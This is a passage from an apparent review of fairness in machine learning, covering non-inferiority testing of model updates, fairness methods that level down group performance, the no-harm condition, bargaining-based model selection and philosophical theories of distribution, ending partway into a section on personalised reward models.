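A fall in recall is harder to detect in a small group. Suppose an update turns 7.5 per cent of a group's answers from right to wrong and 2.5 per cent from wrong to right, so recall falls by 5 points. At the 5 per cent significance level, a test with 50 examples would detect this less than a third of the time, while one with 400 would detect it more than nine times out of ten. A rule that blocks an update only when the fall is statistically significant therefore gives the least protection to the groups with the least data, and gives developers a reason to test less.

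### Tests that put the burden on the new model

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the new model is worse by at least some stated margin, and the model passes only if the data rule this out. The developer should choose the margin before seeing the results.

Comparing both models on the same examples makes such a test much more precise, because examples that both get right or both get wrong add little noise. If b is the share of examples that turn right and c is the share that turn wrong, the change in recall is b − c, and its standard error is

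√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n).

Suppose the old model correctly labels 360 of 400 examples. The new model corrects 14 of the old model's errors but makes 12 new ones, so recall rises from 90 to 90.5 per cent. The standard error of this change is 1.27 points, and the lower limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.5 − 1.645 × 1.27 = −1.6 points. The new model passes if the margin is 2 points but not if it is 1 point.

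If the developer had tested the two models on separate sets of 400 examples, the lower limit would have been about −3 points, and the new model would have failed in both cases. With the same rates on only 50 shared examples, the lower limit would have been −5.4 points. Having too little data makes the new model more likely to fail this test.

A developer needs about 1,000 examples from a group to have an 80 per cent chance of passing the test with a margin of 2 points, if the two models are equally good and give different results on 6.5 per cent of the examples. If 20 groups all have to pass and their tests are independent, each group needs about 2,500 examples to keep the overall chance at 80 per cent. Testing several groups does not require a correction for false approvals, because a harmful update would still have to pass the test for the group it harms.

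Many rare classes will never have that much test data. The developer then has to collect more, accept a wider margin, or keep the old model. Choosing the margin also means deciding how much harm to tolerate, which is not a statistical question. Small permitted losses can also add up, since five updates in a row could each lower a group's recall by almost 2 points. Comparing every update with the same fixed model, as in the audits that Ceross and Zhu study, would reveal this decline.

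### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

The worst group's score is low partly by chance, especially when the test is small. If a model has a true recall of 90 per cent in each of 20 groups, the lowest measured recall will average about 82 per cent with 50 test examples per group and about 87 per cent with 400.

This can make a useless update look successful. If a developer picks the group that scored 82 per cent, makes an update that has no effect and tests that group on new examples, its recall will appear to rise by about 8 points. Testing the old model on the same new examples would show the same rise.

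The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate true accuracy. Balestriero and colleagues calculated that average ImageNet accuracy would rise from 77.1 to 79.4 per cent if every class could use its best crop size. The 79.4 figure is probably somewhat too high, because they chose each class's best size using the same test results they then averaged. Kirichenko and colleagues measured each class's drop in accuracy from its best result across all crop sizes, so chance probably made some of those drops look larger too.

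## Fairness methods that make groups worse off

Pruning and updates can harm a group as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Methods meant to make a model fairer can also harm groups, sometimes all of them. This is because most aim to narrow a performance gap between groups, which can be done by making the better-served group worse off.

### Equal recall in cancer screening

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) imagine a system that predicts who will develop lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. For illustration, suppose that 1,000 patients in each group will develop cancer. The system flags everyone with an estimated risk of at least 50 per cent, which catches 900 of these patients in the white group and 700 in the Black group. Suppose also that the estimates are accurate and that, around this threshold,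 each group has 20 patients at every percentage point of risk.

The developer first lowers the threshold for Black patients to 40 per cent. The system then flags 200 more people with an average risk of 45 per cent, so it finds 90 more cancers and raises 110 more false alarms. The developer then raises the threshold for white patients to 60 per cent. The system no longer flags 200 people with an average risk of 55 per cent, so it misses 110 more cancers and raises 90 fewer false alarms.

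| Thresholds | White recall | Black recall | Gap (points) | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 90% | 70% | 20 | 0 |
| 40% for Black patients, 50% for white | 90% | 79% | 11 | 20 |
| 40% for Black patients, 60% for white | 79% | 79% | 0 | 40 |
| About 22% for Black patients, 50% for white | 90% | 90% | 0 | 153 |

The last two rows both give equal recall, but the third has far fewer extra errors. Changing the label of a patient whose risk is close to 50 per cent barely reduces accuracy, because the system was nearly as likely to be wrong as right about that patient. A method that maximises accuracy while keeping recall equal will therefore change uncertain labels in both groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues give this explanation and cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that the strategy is optimal when a model's confidence scores are accurate.

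Raising the threshold for white patients spares 90 of them an unnecessary check but leaves 110 others untreated, and it leads to no additional cancers being found in Black patients.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. With Fairlearn, they predicted income from the Adult data under three fairness measures. Each time, the method raised the measured rate for the worse-off group and lowered it for the better-off group, which was men on two measures and women on the third. They leave open whether these cases count as levelling down, since some of the losses may have been necessary to help the other group. Developers usually report only the gap between groups, so readers cannot tell whether either group ended up worse off.

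### The levelling-down objection

The case for a no-harm condition is strongest when a change harms one group and helps nobody. The developer cannot answer that group's complaint by pointing to anyone who benefited, and could have avoided the harm by keeping the earlier model. Tan and colleagues point out that in medicine, reducing accuracy for a group of patients conflicts with the duties to do good and to avoid harm.

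Levelling down can also fail the people it is supposed to help. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools after a court ordered it to desegregate them. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Closing the pools gave White and Black residents equal access to public pools, but it gave Black residents no new place to swim and showed that the city preferred having no pools to integrating them.

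Philosophers call the underlying argument the levelling-down objection, and its best-known source is Derek Parfit. Mittelstadt and colleagues say it targets strict egalitarianism, the view that equality is good in itself and is all that matters for justice. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it by any means makes things better in at least one respect. Abolishing public housing would be an improvement in that respect, because nobody would have a public home that others lacked. But many people think an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and abolishing public housing would benefit no one.

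Most egalitarians reply that they are pluralists, who value equality alongside other things such as welfare. A pluralist can accept that abolishing public housing would improve matters in one respect and still oppose it, because the loss of welfare matters more. Equality can also be valuable for its effects, such as reducing stigma. In Benton County, Oregon, officials stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether the state had to let same-sex couples marry. Everyone temporarily lost a benefit, but gay and lesbian residents saw the suspension as support for their cause.

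Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that such justifications rarely apply to machine learning, because lowering recall for one group does not usually free up resources for another. One exception is a clinic that can scan only a fixed number of people, where flagging fewer white patients makes room to scan more Black patients.

### When a penalty rewards harm

Many fairness methods are pluralist in form, since they minimise the average loss plus a penalty for unequal treatment. Whether such a method levels down depends on the size of the penalty. Take two groups with shares ρ₁ and ρ₂ of the data, where the first has the lower loss, and a penalty of c times the gap. The training objective is

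ρ₁L₁ + ρ₂L₂ + c(L₂ − L₁) = (ρ₁ − c)L₁ + (ρ₂ + c)L₂.

If c is larger than ρ₁, the factor in front of L₁ is negative, so raising the better-served group's loss lowers the objective. Suppose the groups are equally large, c is 1, and the losses are 0.20 and 0.40. The objective is then 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. A model with a loss of 0.41 on both groups has an objective of 0.41, so training would select it over the first model even though both groups are worse off. If c is smaller than both shares, lowering either group's loss always lowers the objective, so the best model is Pareto efficient.

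Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization: An Efficient Bilevel Framework*, show that penalties can lead to inefficient models on real data. They predicted employment from three samples of US census records and gradually strengthened a penalty for unequal treatment of men and women. In all three samples, the penalised models moved well away from the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto efficient models, so other models would have served at least one of the two groups better without harming the other. Their penalty used a different measure of unfairness from the gap in loss, so the limit on c does not apply to it directly.

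Fairness constraints, which set a maximum level of unfairness, can have similar effects. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) studied classifiers that separate two labels with a straight boundary. Their constraint limits the covariance between group membership and a person's distance from the boundary, so that neither group lies much further towards the favourable side. They measured each group's welfare by the share of its members who receive a positive decision, such as a loan.

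They prove that whenever the constraint affects the classifier and still allows some unfairness, there is a way to tighten it that leaves neither group better off. In some cases, tightening it leaves both groups worse off. For example, approval rates of 50 and 30 per cent could fall to 35 and 28 per cent, which narrows the gap from 20 points to 7. A stricter constraint can therefore do harm, though these results don't show that it always does. The measure also counts every approval as a benefit, even a loan that the borrower cannot repay.

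### Image models that got worse for everyone

Large neural networks can fit almost every training image, as on Waterbirds, so a rule that requires equal errors on the training data has nothing left to correct. Any gap between groups on new images comes from differences in how well the network generalises to each group.

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested a range of fairness methods on CelebA, with men and women as the groups. They averaged the results over 13 attributes that the networks had to recognise. Every existing method lowered accuracy for the worse-served group compared with the same kind of network without the method. Most narrowed the gap in recall, but all except one also lowered recall itself.

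A method can narrow a gap between groups on new images without any information about that gap, because damaging a network until its predictions are closer to random guesses can make it look fairer. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that some penalties may do this by adding noise to the gradients.

Their own method creates extra training images by using an image-generating network to blend a photograph with similar ones that share its label. This gives the classifier more varied examples. One version creates images for all groups, and an adaptive version concentrates on whichever group is doing worst on a separate set of images. The table shows averages over 32 attributes. In the second comparison, the four groups are defined by sex and whether the person has the attribute.

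| Comparison | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in recall between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 10,000 images | Ordinary training | 89.4% | 85.7% | 23.2 points |
| Two groups, 10,000 images | Extra images for all | 89.6% | 85.9% | 24.7 points |
| Four groups, 160,000 images | Ordinary training | 87.4% | 61.7% | 22.0 points |
| Four groups, 160,000 images | Adaptive version | 85.8% | 68.1% | 12.3 points |

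With two groups, average and worst-group accuracy both rose slightly, but the gap in recall widened, so a developer who looked only at that gap would have rejected the improvement. With four groups, the worst group gained 6.3 points while average accuracy fell by 1.6 points, so other groups must have lost accuracy on some attributes. In the comparison with existing methods, the extra images also lowered recall, so whether they did harm depends on which measure is used. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its error on the worst group and collecting more data for that group.

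### Minimum performance levels

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality between groups with a minimum that every group must reach, such as a recall of at least 79 per cent. In the cancer example, the developer would have to use the lower threshold for Black patients but would have no reason to raise the threshold for white patients.

A test of the idea on the Adult data used separate thresholds for men and women. An ordinary equality rule raised the share of women whom the model labelled high earners and lowered the share of men. Setting a minimum share instead raised the women's share by the same amount, left the men's unchanged and reduced accuracy less. Raising the women's share to the men's original level reduced accuracy more than the equality rule did.

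A minimum for one measure does not limit other kinds of error. For instance, a screening system that flags everyone has perfect recall, but it also flags every healthy person. Somebody also has to choose the minimum, which Mittelstadt and colleagues see as an advantage because it forces people to discuss how much harm is acceptable. A minimum also allows a group's results to get worse as long as they stay above it. An update that lowered white patients' recall from 90 to 85 per cent would still meet a minimum of 79 per cent.

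### The no-harm condition and its history

The no-harm condition does protect it, by comparing each group's results with those of a baseline model. Write Rₐ(h) for the expected loss of model h on new examples from group a, and h₀ for the baseline. The condition is

Rₐ(h) ≤ Rₐ(h₀) for every group a.

Tan and colleagues connect this idea with two papers from 2019. In the first, Ustun and colleagues trained a separate model for each group. If hₐ is the model for group a, their approach asks for

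Rₐ(hₐ) ≤ Rₐ(h₀) and Rₐ(hₐ) ≤ Rₐ(h_b) for every other group b,

where h₀ is a single model trained on everyone. The first inequality is the no-harm condition. The second means that no group would do better with another group's model. Using such a system requires knowing which group each person belongs to.

In the second paper, Martinez and Bertran looked for a Pareto efficient model with the smallest possible gaps between groups. This rules out unnecessary harm, but a group can still do worse than under the baseline if this helps another group. Later work by Yin and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid harm by having the model pass some decisions to people.

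A fairness method described as "harmless" can still raise one group's loss. In *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) require only that the average loss does not rise. Within that limit, their method makes the losses of individual examples as similar as possible, so it needs no information about groups.

### How often fairness methods avoid harm

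Tan and colleagues built a benchmark called NH-Fair to test how often fairness methods meet the no-harm condition. Besides Waterbirds, it includes six datasets with demographic groups:

- CelebA, where the model recognises wavy hair and the groups are women and men.
- UTKFace, where it predicts gender and the groups are white and non-white people.
- FairFace, where it predicts one of seven ethnic categories and the groups are women and men.
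- Facet, where it decides whether a face is visible and the groups are again women and men.
- HAM10000, where it detects malignant skin lesions and the groups are younger and older patients.
- Fitzpatrick17k, where it also detects malignant skin conditions and the groups are people with lighter and darker skin.

A poorly trained baseline would make almost any fairness method look harmless. The researchers therefore tuned ordinary training as carefully as the methods they compared with it, and the whole study took more than 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. For their baseline, they chose the ordinary model whose results came closest to the best that any ordinary model achieved for each group. The choice of optimiser, learning rate and pretrained weights affected fairness more than network depth or batch size did. Studies that use the same settings for every method can therefore give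 misleading comparisons.

They then sorted the results into four zones. "Optimal" means that both groups do better than under the baseline. "Sub-optimal" means that the worse-served group gains and the other loses, "degradation" that both lose, and "unwanted" that only the better-served group gains. For each method, the table shows how many datasets fell into each zone on test images.

| Method | Optimal | Sub-optimal | Degradation | Unwanted |
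|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment (random changes to training images) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FSCL (similar features for each class across groups) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Last-layer retraining | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Group DRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Separate classifiers for each group | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| GapReg (a penalty on the gap between groups) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Seven other methods | 14 | 3 | 21 | 10 |
| Total | 29 | 9 | 39 | 13 |

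Only 29 of the 90 results were better for both groups, while 39 were worse for both. RandAugment, which was not designed for fairness, was the only method that helped both groups on every dataset. Without it, 22 of 83 results were better for both groups. That is about a quarter, which is roughly what we would expect by chance if the methods had no real effect and the two groups' results moved independently.

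GapReg's results on CelebA are a clear case of levelling down. The method narrowed the accuracy gap between women and men from 6.8 to 5.9 percentage points, but accuracy fell in both groups, from 83.8 to 83.2 per cent in the worse-served group and from 90.5 to 89.1 per cent in the better-served group. GapReg still had the best score of all the methods on equalised odds, which compares how often the model is right for members of each group with the same true label.

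RandAugment, by contrast, widened the accuracy gap on five of the seven datasets because the better-served group gained more. The worse-served group gained only 0.1 points on CelebA, and its score on HAM10000 was the same to two decimal places. Random cropping harmed some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so changing the training images may harm smaller groups even when it helps two broad ones.

A developer also cannot be sure in advance which zone a method will fall into. The researchers chose each method's settings on separate validation images, and the method fell into the same zone on the test images as on the validation images in only 49 of the 90 cases.

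### Vision-language models

Tan and colleagues also tested models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, that handle both images and text, without training them on the tasks. On UTKFace, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters beat the tuned baseline for both groups. Its accuracy in the worse-served group was 96.9 per cent, compared with 91.8 per cent for the baseline, and the gap between its accuracy in the two groups was smaller.

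On CelebA, the same model had a gap of 4.5 points, smaller than the baseline's 6.8, but only because it was less accurate for everyone. Its accuracy in the worse-served group was 72.2 per cent, compared with the baseline's 83.8 per cent. Llama 4 Scout came closer to the baseline, with 80.5 per cent in the worse-served group and a gap of 7.6 points.

Larger models were usually more accurate but not reliably fairer. The table shows averages over the five datasets used to test these models.

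| Model | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | Worse-served group | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 | 68.2% | 66.1% | 3.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 34 | 70.8% | 66.9% | 7.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 67.3% | 61.6% | 10.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 73.5% | 72.6% | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 75.8% | 74.4% | 3.2 |

The gap between groups is almost twice as large for the larger LLaVA model as for the smaller one, but the larger model's average accuracy in the worse-served group is slightly higher. Someone who compared only the gaps would choose the smaller model, even though its average accuracy is no higher in either group.

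### Choosing a model on the Pareto frontier

Tanji and colleagues propose a method, BADR, that improves a chosen fairness measure without leaving the Pareto frontier. Instead of adding a penalty to the loss, it adjusts how much each group counts. Let λₐ be the weight of group a, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one, and let w_λ be the model that minimises the weighted loss

λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … + λ_S L_S,

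where S is the number of groups. BADR looks for the weights that make w_λ as fair as possible. Researchers call this a bilevel problem, because one minimisation sits inside another. Solving the inner problem exactly for every choice of weights would be slow, so the algorithm updates the model and the weights together.

The fairness measure affects only the weights, which cannot be negative, so the method does not reward raising a group's loss for its own sake. Pareto efficiency is guaranteed if each group's loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. This is true of logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, but not of neural networks.

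Tanji and colleagues compared BADR with four simpler ways of choosing a Pareto efficient model, such as weighting all groups equally or training for the worst group. On 102 sets of census records, all five had an average test accuracy of about 76 per cent. BADR's average unfairness score was 0.295, while the others scored between 0.318 and 0.347.

A method can stay on the frontier and still violate the no-harm condition. A model that truly minimises the average training loss is already on the frontier, so moving to any other point there with different group losses raises the training loss for at least one group. BADR can affect which groups gain and lose, but it cannot lower one group's training loss below that model's without raising another's. To help one group without harming another, a developer has to change something else, such as the training data, the type of model or how well it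 generalises to new cases.

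## Whether "no group gets worse" is a sound fairness rule

A rule for choosing a model can sound fair and still leave a group worse off than if everyone had received the same prediction. Han and colleagues give an example that uses 2018 census survey data to predict the incomes of full-time workers in North Dakota from their age. Their baseline model predicted the average income for everyone. They also fitted the best straight line for white workers alone and for non-white workers alone. A group's possible improvement is how much lower the loss of its own best line is than the baseline's loss on that group. This improvement was about ten times as large for non-white workers as for white workers, because age predicted non-white workers' incomes much better.

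A single line for both groups must be a compromise. One way to choose it is to minimise the worst regret, where a group's regret is how much its loss exceeds that of its own best line. This gave non-white workers 82 per cent of their possible improvement and white workers −74 per cent, so white workers did worse than with the constant guess. Han and colleagues instead propose maximin relative improvement, which maximises the smallest fraction of possible improvement that any group gets. This gave each group 57 per cent.

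The two results differ because regret is an absolute amount. If we count white workers' possible improvement as one unit, non-white workers' is about ten. The first line leaves white workers 1.74 units short of their best and non-white workers about 1.8 units short, so the two regrets are almost equal. Switching to the second line protects white workers from harm and lowers their average loss by 1.31 units, but it raises non-white workers' average loss by 2.5 units, almost twice as much. A defender of the no-harm condition has to explain why that is fair.

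### Sharing a model as a bargain

Han and colleagues compare four ways of choosing a shared model. Here, Rₐ(h) is the expected loss of model h on group a, h₀ is the baseline model, and Rₐ* is the lowest loss that any available model achieves on group a.

| Aim | Formula | Bargaining solution |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group loss | minimise the largest Rₐ(h) | Rawlsian |
| Equal gain | maximise the smallest Rₐ(h₀) − Rₐ(h) | Egalitarian |
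| Regret | minimise the largest Rₐ(h) − Rₐ* | Equal loss |
| Relative improvement | maximise the smallest (Rₐ(h₀) − Rₐ(h)) / (Rₐ(h₀) − Rₐ*) | Kalai–Smorodinsky |

The first aim is the same as group DRO's. The names in the last column come from bargaining theory, which studies how parties divide the benefits of an agreement. Here the groups are the parties, and a lower loss is a better outcome for a group. If they fail to agree, they all get the baseline model.

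Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed their solution in 1975. It gives two parties the same fraction of what each could gain, and it is the only solution for two parties with all of these properties:

- No other available model would help one group without harming the other.
- Swapping the names of the groups makes no difference.
- Measuring one group's loss in different units makes no difference.
- If new models become available and the other group's best possible loss stays the same, a group never ends up with a higher loss.

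The better-known Nash solution, which maximises the product of the groups' gains, lacks the last property, so a developer who widened the choice of models could leave a group worse off. With more than two groups, no solution has all four properties. The usual remedy is to weaken the last property and break ties by maximising the second-smallest relative improvement, then the third-smallest, and so on. Han and colleagues suggest that developers first decide which properties matter in their case, and do not claim that relative improvement is always the right choice.

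The third property matters when groups differ in how predictable they are, which is common. Across 400 combinations of US state, input and division by sex or race, one group's possible improvement was between 0.04 and 3.48 times the other's. The two were within about 25 per cent of each other in only 27 per cent of cases. Minimising the worst regret does not always favour the same group. In Hawaii, where age predicted income better for white workers, it gave white workers 78 per cent of their possible improvement and non-white workers 24 per cent. These models used a single input. With four, the tenfold difference in North Dakota shrank to about threefold, so the problem is probably milder in models with many inputs.

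### Why relative improvement harms no group

The proof is short. The baseline model's own relative improvement is zero for every group, because it improves on itself by nothing. If the baseline is one of the available models, the best achievable value of the smallest relative improvement is therefore at least zero. The chosen model reaches that best value, so its relative improvement is at least zero for every group, which means that

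Rₐ(h) ≤ Rₐ(h₀) for every group a.

The same argument works for equal gain. It does not work for regret or worst-group loss, since neither formula refers to the baseline.

The proof requires the baseline model to be available. If a new privacy law bans one of the baseline's inputs, every model still allowed could be worse than the baseline for some group. Han and colleagues point out that the guarantee still holds if at least one available model beats the baseline for every group.

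The proof also assumes that the developer knows each group's expected loss. With a finite sample, the smallest relative improvement can fall short of the best possible value by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the smallest group's sample size. The bound on this shortfall is larger when some group has little room to improve, because the formula divides by a small number. The result does not cover very large networks.

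### An 18-point gain that the rule forbids

A model in use might have an error rate of 5 per cent for one group and 30 per cent for another. The developer can replace it with option A, which has error rates of 5 and 29 per cent, or option B, which has 6 and 12 per cent. The no-harm condition allows A, which is a Pareto improvement. It forbids B because B makes one more error per 100 people in the first group, even though it prevents 18 errors per 100 people in the second.

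If the baseline is an older model with error rates of 8 and 35 per cent, both options meet the condition, so it provides no basis for choosing between them. The table shows the result of applying each of the five rules to the current model, A and B.

| Rule | Baseline of 5% and 30% | Baseline of 8% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| No-harm condition | Allows A but not B | Allows both |
| Equal gain | A | A |
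| Relative improvement | Undefined | B |
| Regret | B | B |
| Worst-group loss | B | B |

(Equal gain ties A with the current model, and the second group's gain breaks the tie.)

With the older baseline, A gives the first group all 3 points of its possible improvement but the second group only 6 of its 23. B gives the first group 2 of its 3 points and the second group all 23, so its smallest relative improvement is 67 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for A. With the current baseline, the first group has no possible improvement, so the formula divides zero by zero.

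The order of updates can also decide the outcome. Under the no-harm condition, a developer who replaces the older model with either A or B can't later switch to the other, because moving from A to B would raise the first group's error rate by one percentage point and moving from B to A would raise the second group's by 17. Both choices satisfy the condition, but the second group's error rate ends up at 29 per cent with A and 12 per cent with B.

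### A veto for the advantaged

The no-harm condition rules out any change that makes a group worse off, however much other groups would gain. The best-served group usually has the most to lose, so the condition will often protect those who are already advantaged. The philosopher John Rawls made a similar point about Pareto efficiency in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). If nobody can reform serfdom without making landowners worse off, then serfdom is efficient, so efficiency alone cannot show that an arrangement is just.

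One reply is that the people who would lose have a complaint of their own. If the first group has 9,000 members and the second has 1,000, replacing the current model with B prevents 180 errors in the second group but adds 90 in the first. The rule can also protect disadvantaged groups, such as the small classes that lose accuracy early in training.

This is a good argument for making developers justify any loss, but a weak one for forbidding all losses. Before adopting B, the developer should check whether another model would help the second group without harming the first. If no such model exists, an 18-point gain for the worst-served group is a strong reason to accept a one-point loss for the other. A rule that allowed a margin of two points, like the margin in a non-inferiority test, would also permit B.

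### An unjust starting point

The condition measures gains and losses from the baseline, regardless of how that baseline came about. The first group's error rate might be 5 per cent only because the developer collected ten times as much data about that group. Under this condition, losing some of that advantage would still count as a harm.

An obvious answer is to choose a different baseline. Han and colleagues recommend a simple default over a model trained on everyone's data, because such a model is already a compromise between the groups, and a group that is happy with the compromise has no reason to bargain. Tan and colleagues' benchmark uses a model of this kind. Rawls judged inequalities against an imagined society in which everyone has an equal share.

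A weak baseline rules out very little, though. If the baseline is a coin toss, with a 50 per cent error rate for both groups, the condition allows A and B but also a model with error rates of 5 and 49 per cent. Developers could then choose whichever baseline makes their model look harmless, so the choice of baseline needs its own justification.

A better reply is that accuracy differs from wealth. A landowner's wealth comes from the serfs' labour, but one group's accurate predictions do not usually cause another group's errors. By collecting more data about the second group, the developer could lower its 30 per cent error rate without raising the first group's 5 per cent. This reply is weaker when the groups have to share a very simple model, like the straight line in North Dakota.

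### Small gains and wide gaps

Meeting the "no group gets worse" condition is poor evidence that a model is fair. Option A meets it but leaves the second group with almost six times the first group's error rate. A model that helped only the first group and widened the gap would also meet it.

Defenders of the rule can answer that it is meant to constrain change, not to define fairness completely. A developer can combine it with a goal, for example by choosing the permitted model with the lowest worst-group loss. With the older baseline, the developer would then choose B. With the current baseline, the developer would choose A, which still leaves the second group 17 points worse off than it would be without the constraint.

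The no-harm condition is useful when nobody can agree on how to weigh one group's losses against another's, because the developer only has to know whether each group's own loss went up. An error might briefly delay someone in the first group but cause someone in the second to lose a job. A developer who minimises the worst-group loss has to decide how many delays are as bad as one lost job. Rules based on regret or equal gain require the same judgement. Relative improvement avoids a common unit, but it assumes that half of one group's possible improvement matters as much as half of another's.

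### Jobs and other scarce goods

If the rule that no group gets worse applied to how 100 jobs are divided among groups, it would forbid any change to the division, because one group can gain jobs only if another loses them.

Applying the condition to mistakes instead might seem better. For example, a firm might have 100 vacancies, with 100 applicants in the first group and 50 in the second who would do the job well. The table compares the firm's current hiring model with a more accurate one.

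| | First group, current | First group, new | Second group, current | Second group, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People hired | 80 | 70 | 20 | 30 |
| Hired and do the job well | 60 | 58 | 12 | 24 |
| Precision | 75% | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Recall | 60% | 58% | 24% | 48% |

The new model gives the firm 82 good employees instead of 72, and its precision is higher for both groups. However, the first group's recall falls by two points, so the model meets the condition for precision but not for recall.

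The best defence is that people have a stronger claim to an accurate assessment than to a job they would do badly. Eight of the ten jobs that the first group loses would have gone to people who would not have done them well. But the other two would have gone to good hires, who could reasonably object. When places are limited, a more accurate model usually displaces somebody who deserved a place, so the no-harm condition is a poor guide to allocating places.

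### What theories of justice would choose

The main philosophical theories of distribution give no special status to the model already in use. Philosophers did not develop them for error rates, so applying them to A and B requires some assumptions. The main one is that the group with more errors is worse off. This can be false. For example, a system that recommends luxury goods might make more errors for the rich.

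Strict equality favours B, because the gap between the groups is 6 points under B and 24 under A. But this rule would also rank a model with a 30 per cent error rate for both groups above either option, which is levelling down.

Parfit distinguished equality from priority in his lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991). On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but gaps do not matter in themselves. This view gives no reason to favour 30 per cent for everyone. B is usually better than A on this view, although the sizes of the groups matter. With 9,500 people in the first group and 500 in the second, A leads to 620 errors and B to 630. B adds 95 errors in the first group and avoids 85 in the second, so it is better if avoiding an error in the second group counts more than about 1.12 times as much as avoiding one in the first.

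Rawls's difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Applied to the two groups, it selects B no matter how small the second group is. But Rawls applied it to the basic structure of society (its main political and economic institutions) and to people's prospects over a whole life. He also ranked it below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he wrote that the principle was not meant for small-scale cases, such as how a doctor should treat patients.

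Machine-learning researchers therefore use the word "Rawlsian" by analogy, and they differ in what they mean by it. Han and colleagues use it for minimising the worst group's loss, and Wang and colleagues for reducing differences in performance between groups, which is closer to strict equality.

Sufficiency is the view that everyone should have enough. Harry Frankfurt defended it in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), arguing that it does not matter in itself whether some have more than others. Its implications for A and B depend on the highest acceptable error rate. If the limit is 15 per cent, only B is good enough for both groups. If it is 35 per cent, the current model is already good enough for both, so sufficiency gives no reason to change it. If it is 5.5 per cent, no option is good enough for the second group and all but B are good enough for the first, so someone who wants as many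 groups as possible to have enough would keep the current model or choose A.

Most of these views give a reason to choose B, so someone who holds one of those views should not accept the no-harm condition as an absolute rule. They could still use it as a warning that a change makes some group worse off.

### Minimax Pareto fairness

Martinez and colleagues propose a rule that needs no baseline. They call a model free of unnecessary harm if it is Pareto efficient, so a group may do worse than it does now as long as another group benefits. Many models usually pass this test. Tanji and colleagues choose among them with whatever fairness measure the developer prefers, whereas Martinez and colleagues choose the one with the lowest worst-group loss. In the earlier example, A and B are both efficient, and Martinez and colleagues would choose B.

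A simple case shows how this rule differs from the others. Two equally large groups of applicants have the same test score, and a model has to give all of them the same probability of success, q. In fact, 90 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second will succeed. If the loss is the squared difference between q and the outcome (1 for success and 0 for failure), a group with success rate p has an expected loss of

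p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the extra loss from giving both groups the same prediction. The baseline predicts 50 per cent for both groups, which gives each a loss of 0.25.

| Aim | Prediction q | First group's loss | Second group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss, or lowest worst regret | 75% | 0.113 | 0.263 |
| Relative improvement | 66% | 0.148 | 0.244 |
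| Minimax Pareto fairness, or equal gain | 60% | 0.180 | 0.240 |
| Equal losses | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The first row repeats the North Dakota problem, since the second group does worse than under the baseline. With a prediction of 66 per cent, each group gets 64 per cent of its possible improvement. Minimax Pareto fairness gives the second group its own best prediction. Compared with the model that has the lowest average loss, this raises the better-served first group's loss by 0.068, about three times the 0.023 by which it lowers the second group's. If the model with the lowest average loss is the baseline, the no-harm condition rules out this change.

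In this case, equal losses are worse for both groups than minimax Pareto fairness. Martinez and colleagues prove that equal losses can never be better for any group. If a model gives every group a loss of c, its worst-group loss is c. The minimax model has the lowest possible worst-group loss, so none of its groups can have a loss above c. If a policy requires equal losses anyway, a developer can start from the minimax model and deliberately worsen its predictions for the better-served groups. No group then does worse than it would under any other model with equal losses. Martinez and colleagues leave the decision to policymakers.

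If a developer minimises a weighted sum of the group losses and can choose any function of the inputs, the best prediction for a given input is a weighted average of the groups' true success rates for that input. Each group's share of that average depends on the weight the developer gives its loss and on how common the input is within the group. The groups don't conflict if people with the same inputs have the same chance of success in every group. They also don't conflict if the inputs reveal which group a person belongs to, because the model can then make a different prediction for each group. For the two groups of applicants, a second input that distinguished them would let the model predict 90 per cent for one and 60 per cent for the other.

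### When users want different answers

Conflict between groups can be sharper in reward models, which score a language model's possible responses by how much people would like them. Developers then train the language model to give responses that score higher. If most users prefer the first of two responses and a minority prefers the second, a reward model that gives everyone the same scores must be wrong about one of the groups. Both groups can gain only if the scores depend on the user.

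In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) try to help users with rare preferences without harming the rest. They start from a personalised reward model, which takes into account who the user is and what they liked before. Training on all the data suits the majority, so they make a copy of the model for each minority group and train it further on that group's choices. They then train a single model to imitate whichever copy suits the user in each training example. The method needs users' group labels only during training.

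The table shows how often four kinds of model correctly predicted which of two responses a user would prefer. In the first dataset, Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15 per cent of users whose preferences are least common. In the second, DSP, it is three types of user who each make up 5 per cent.

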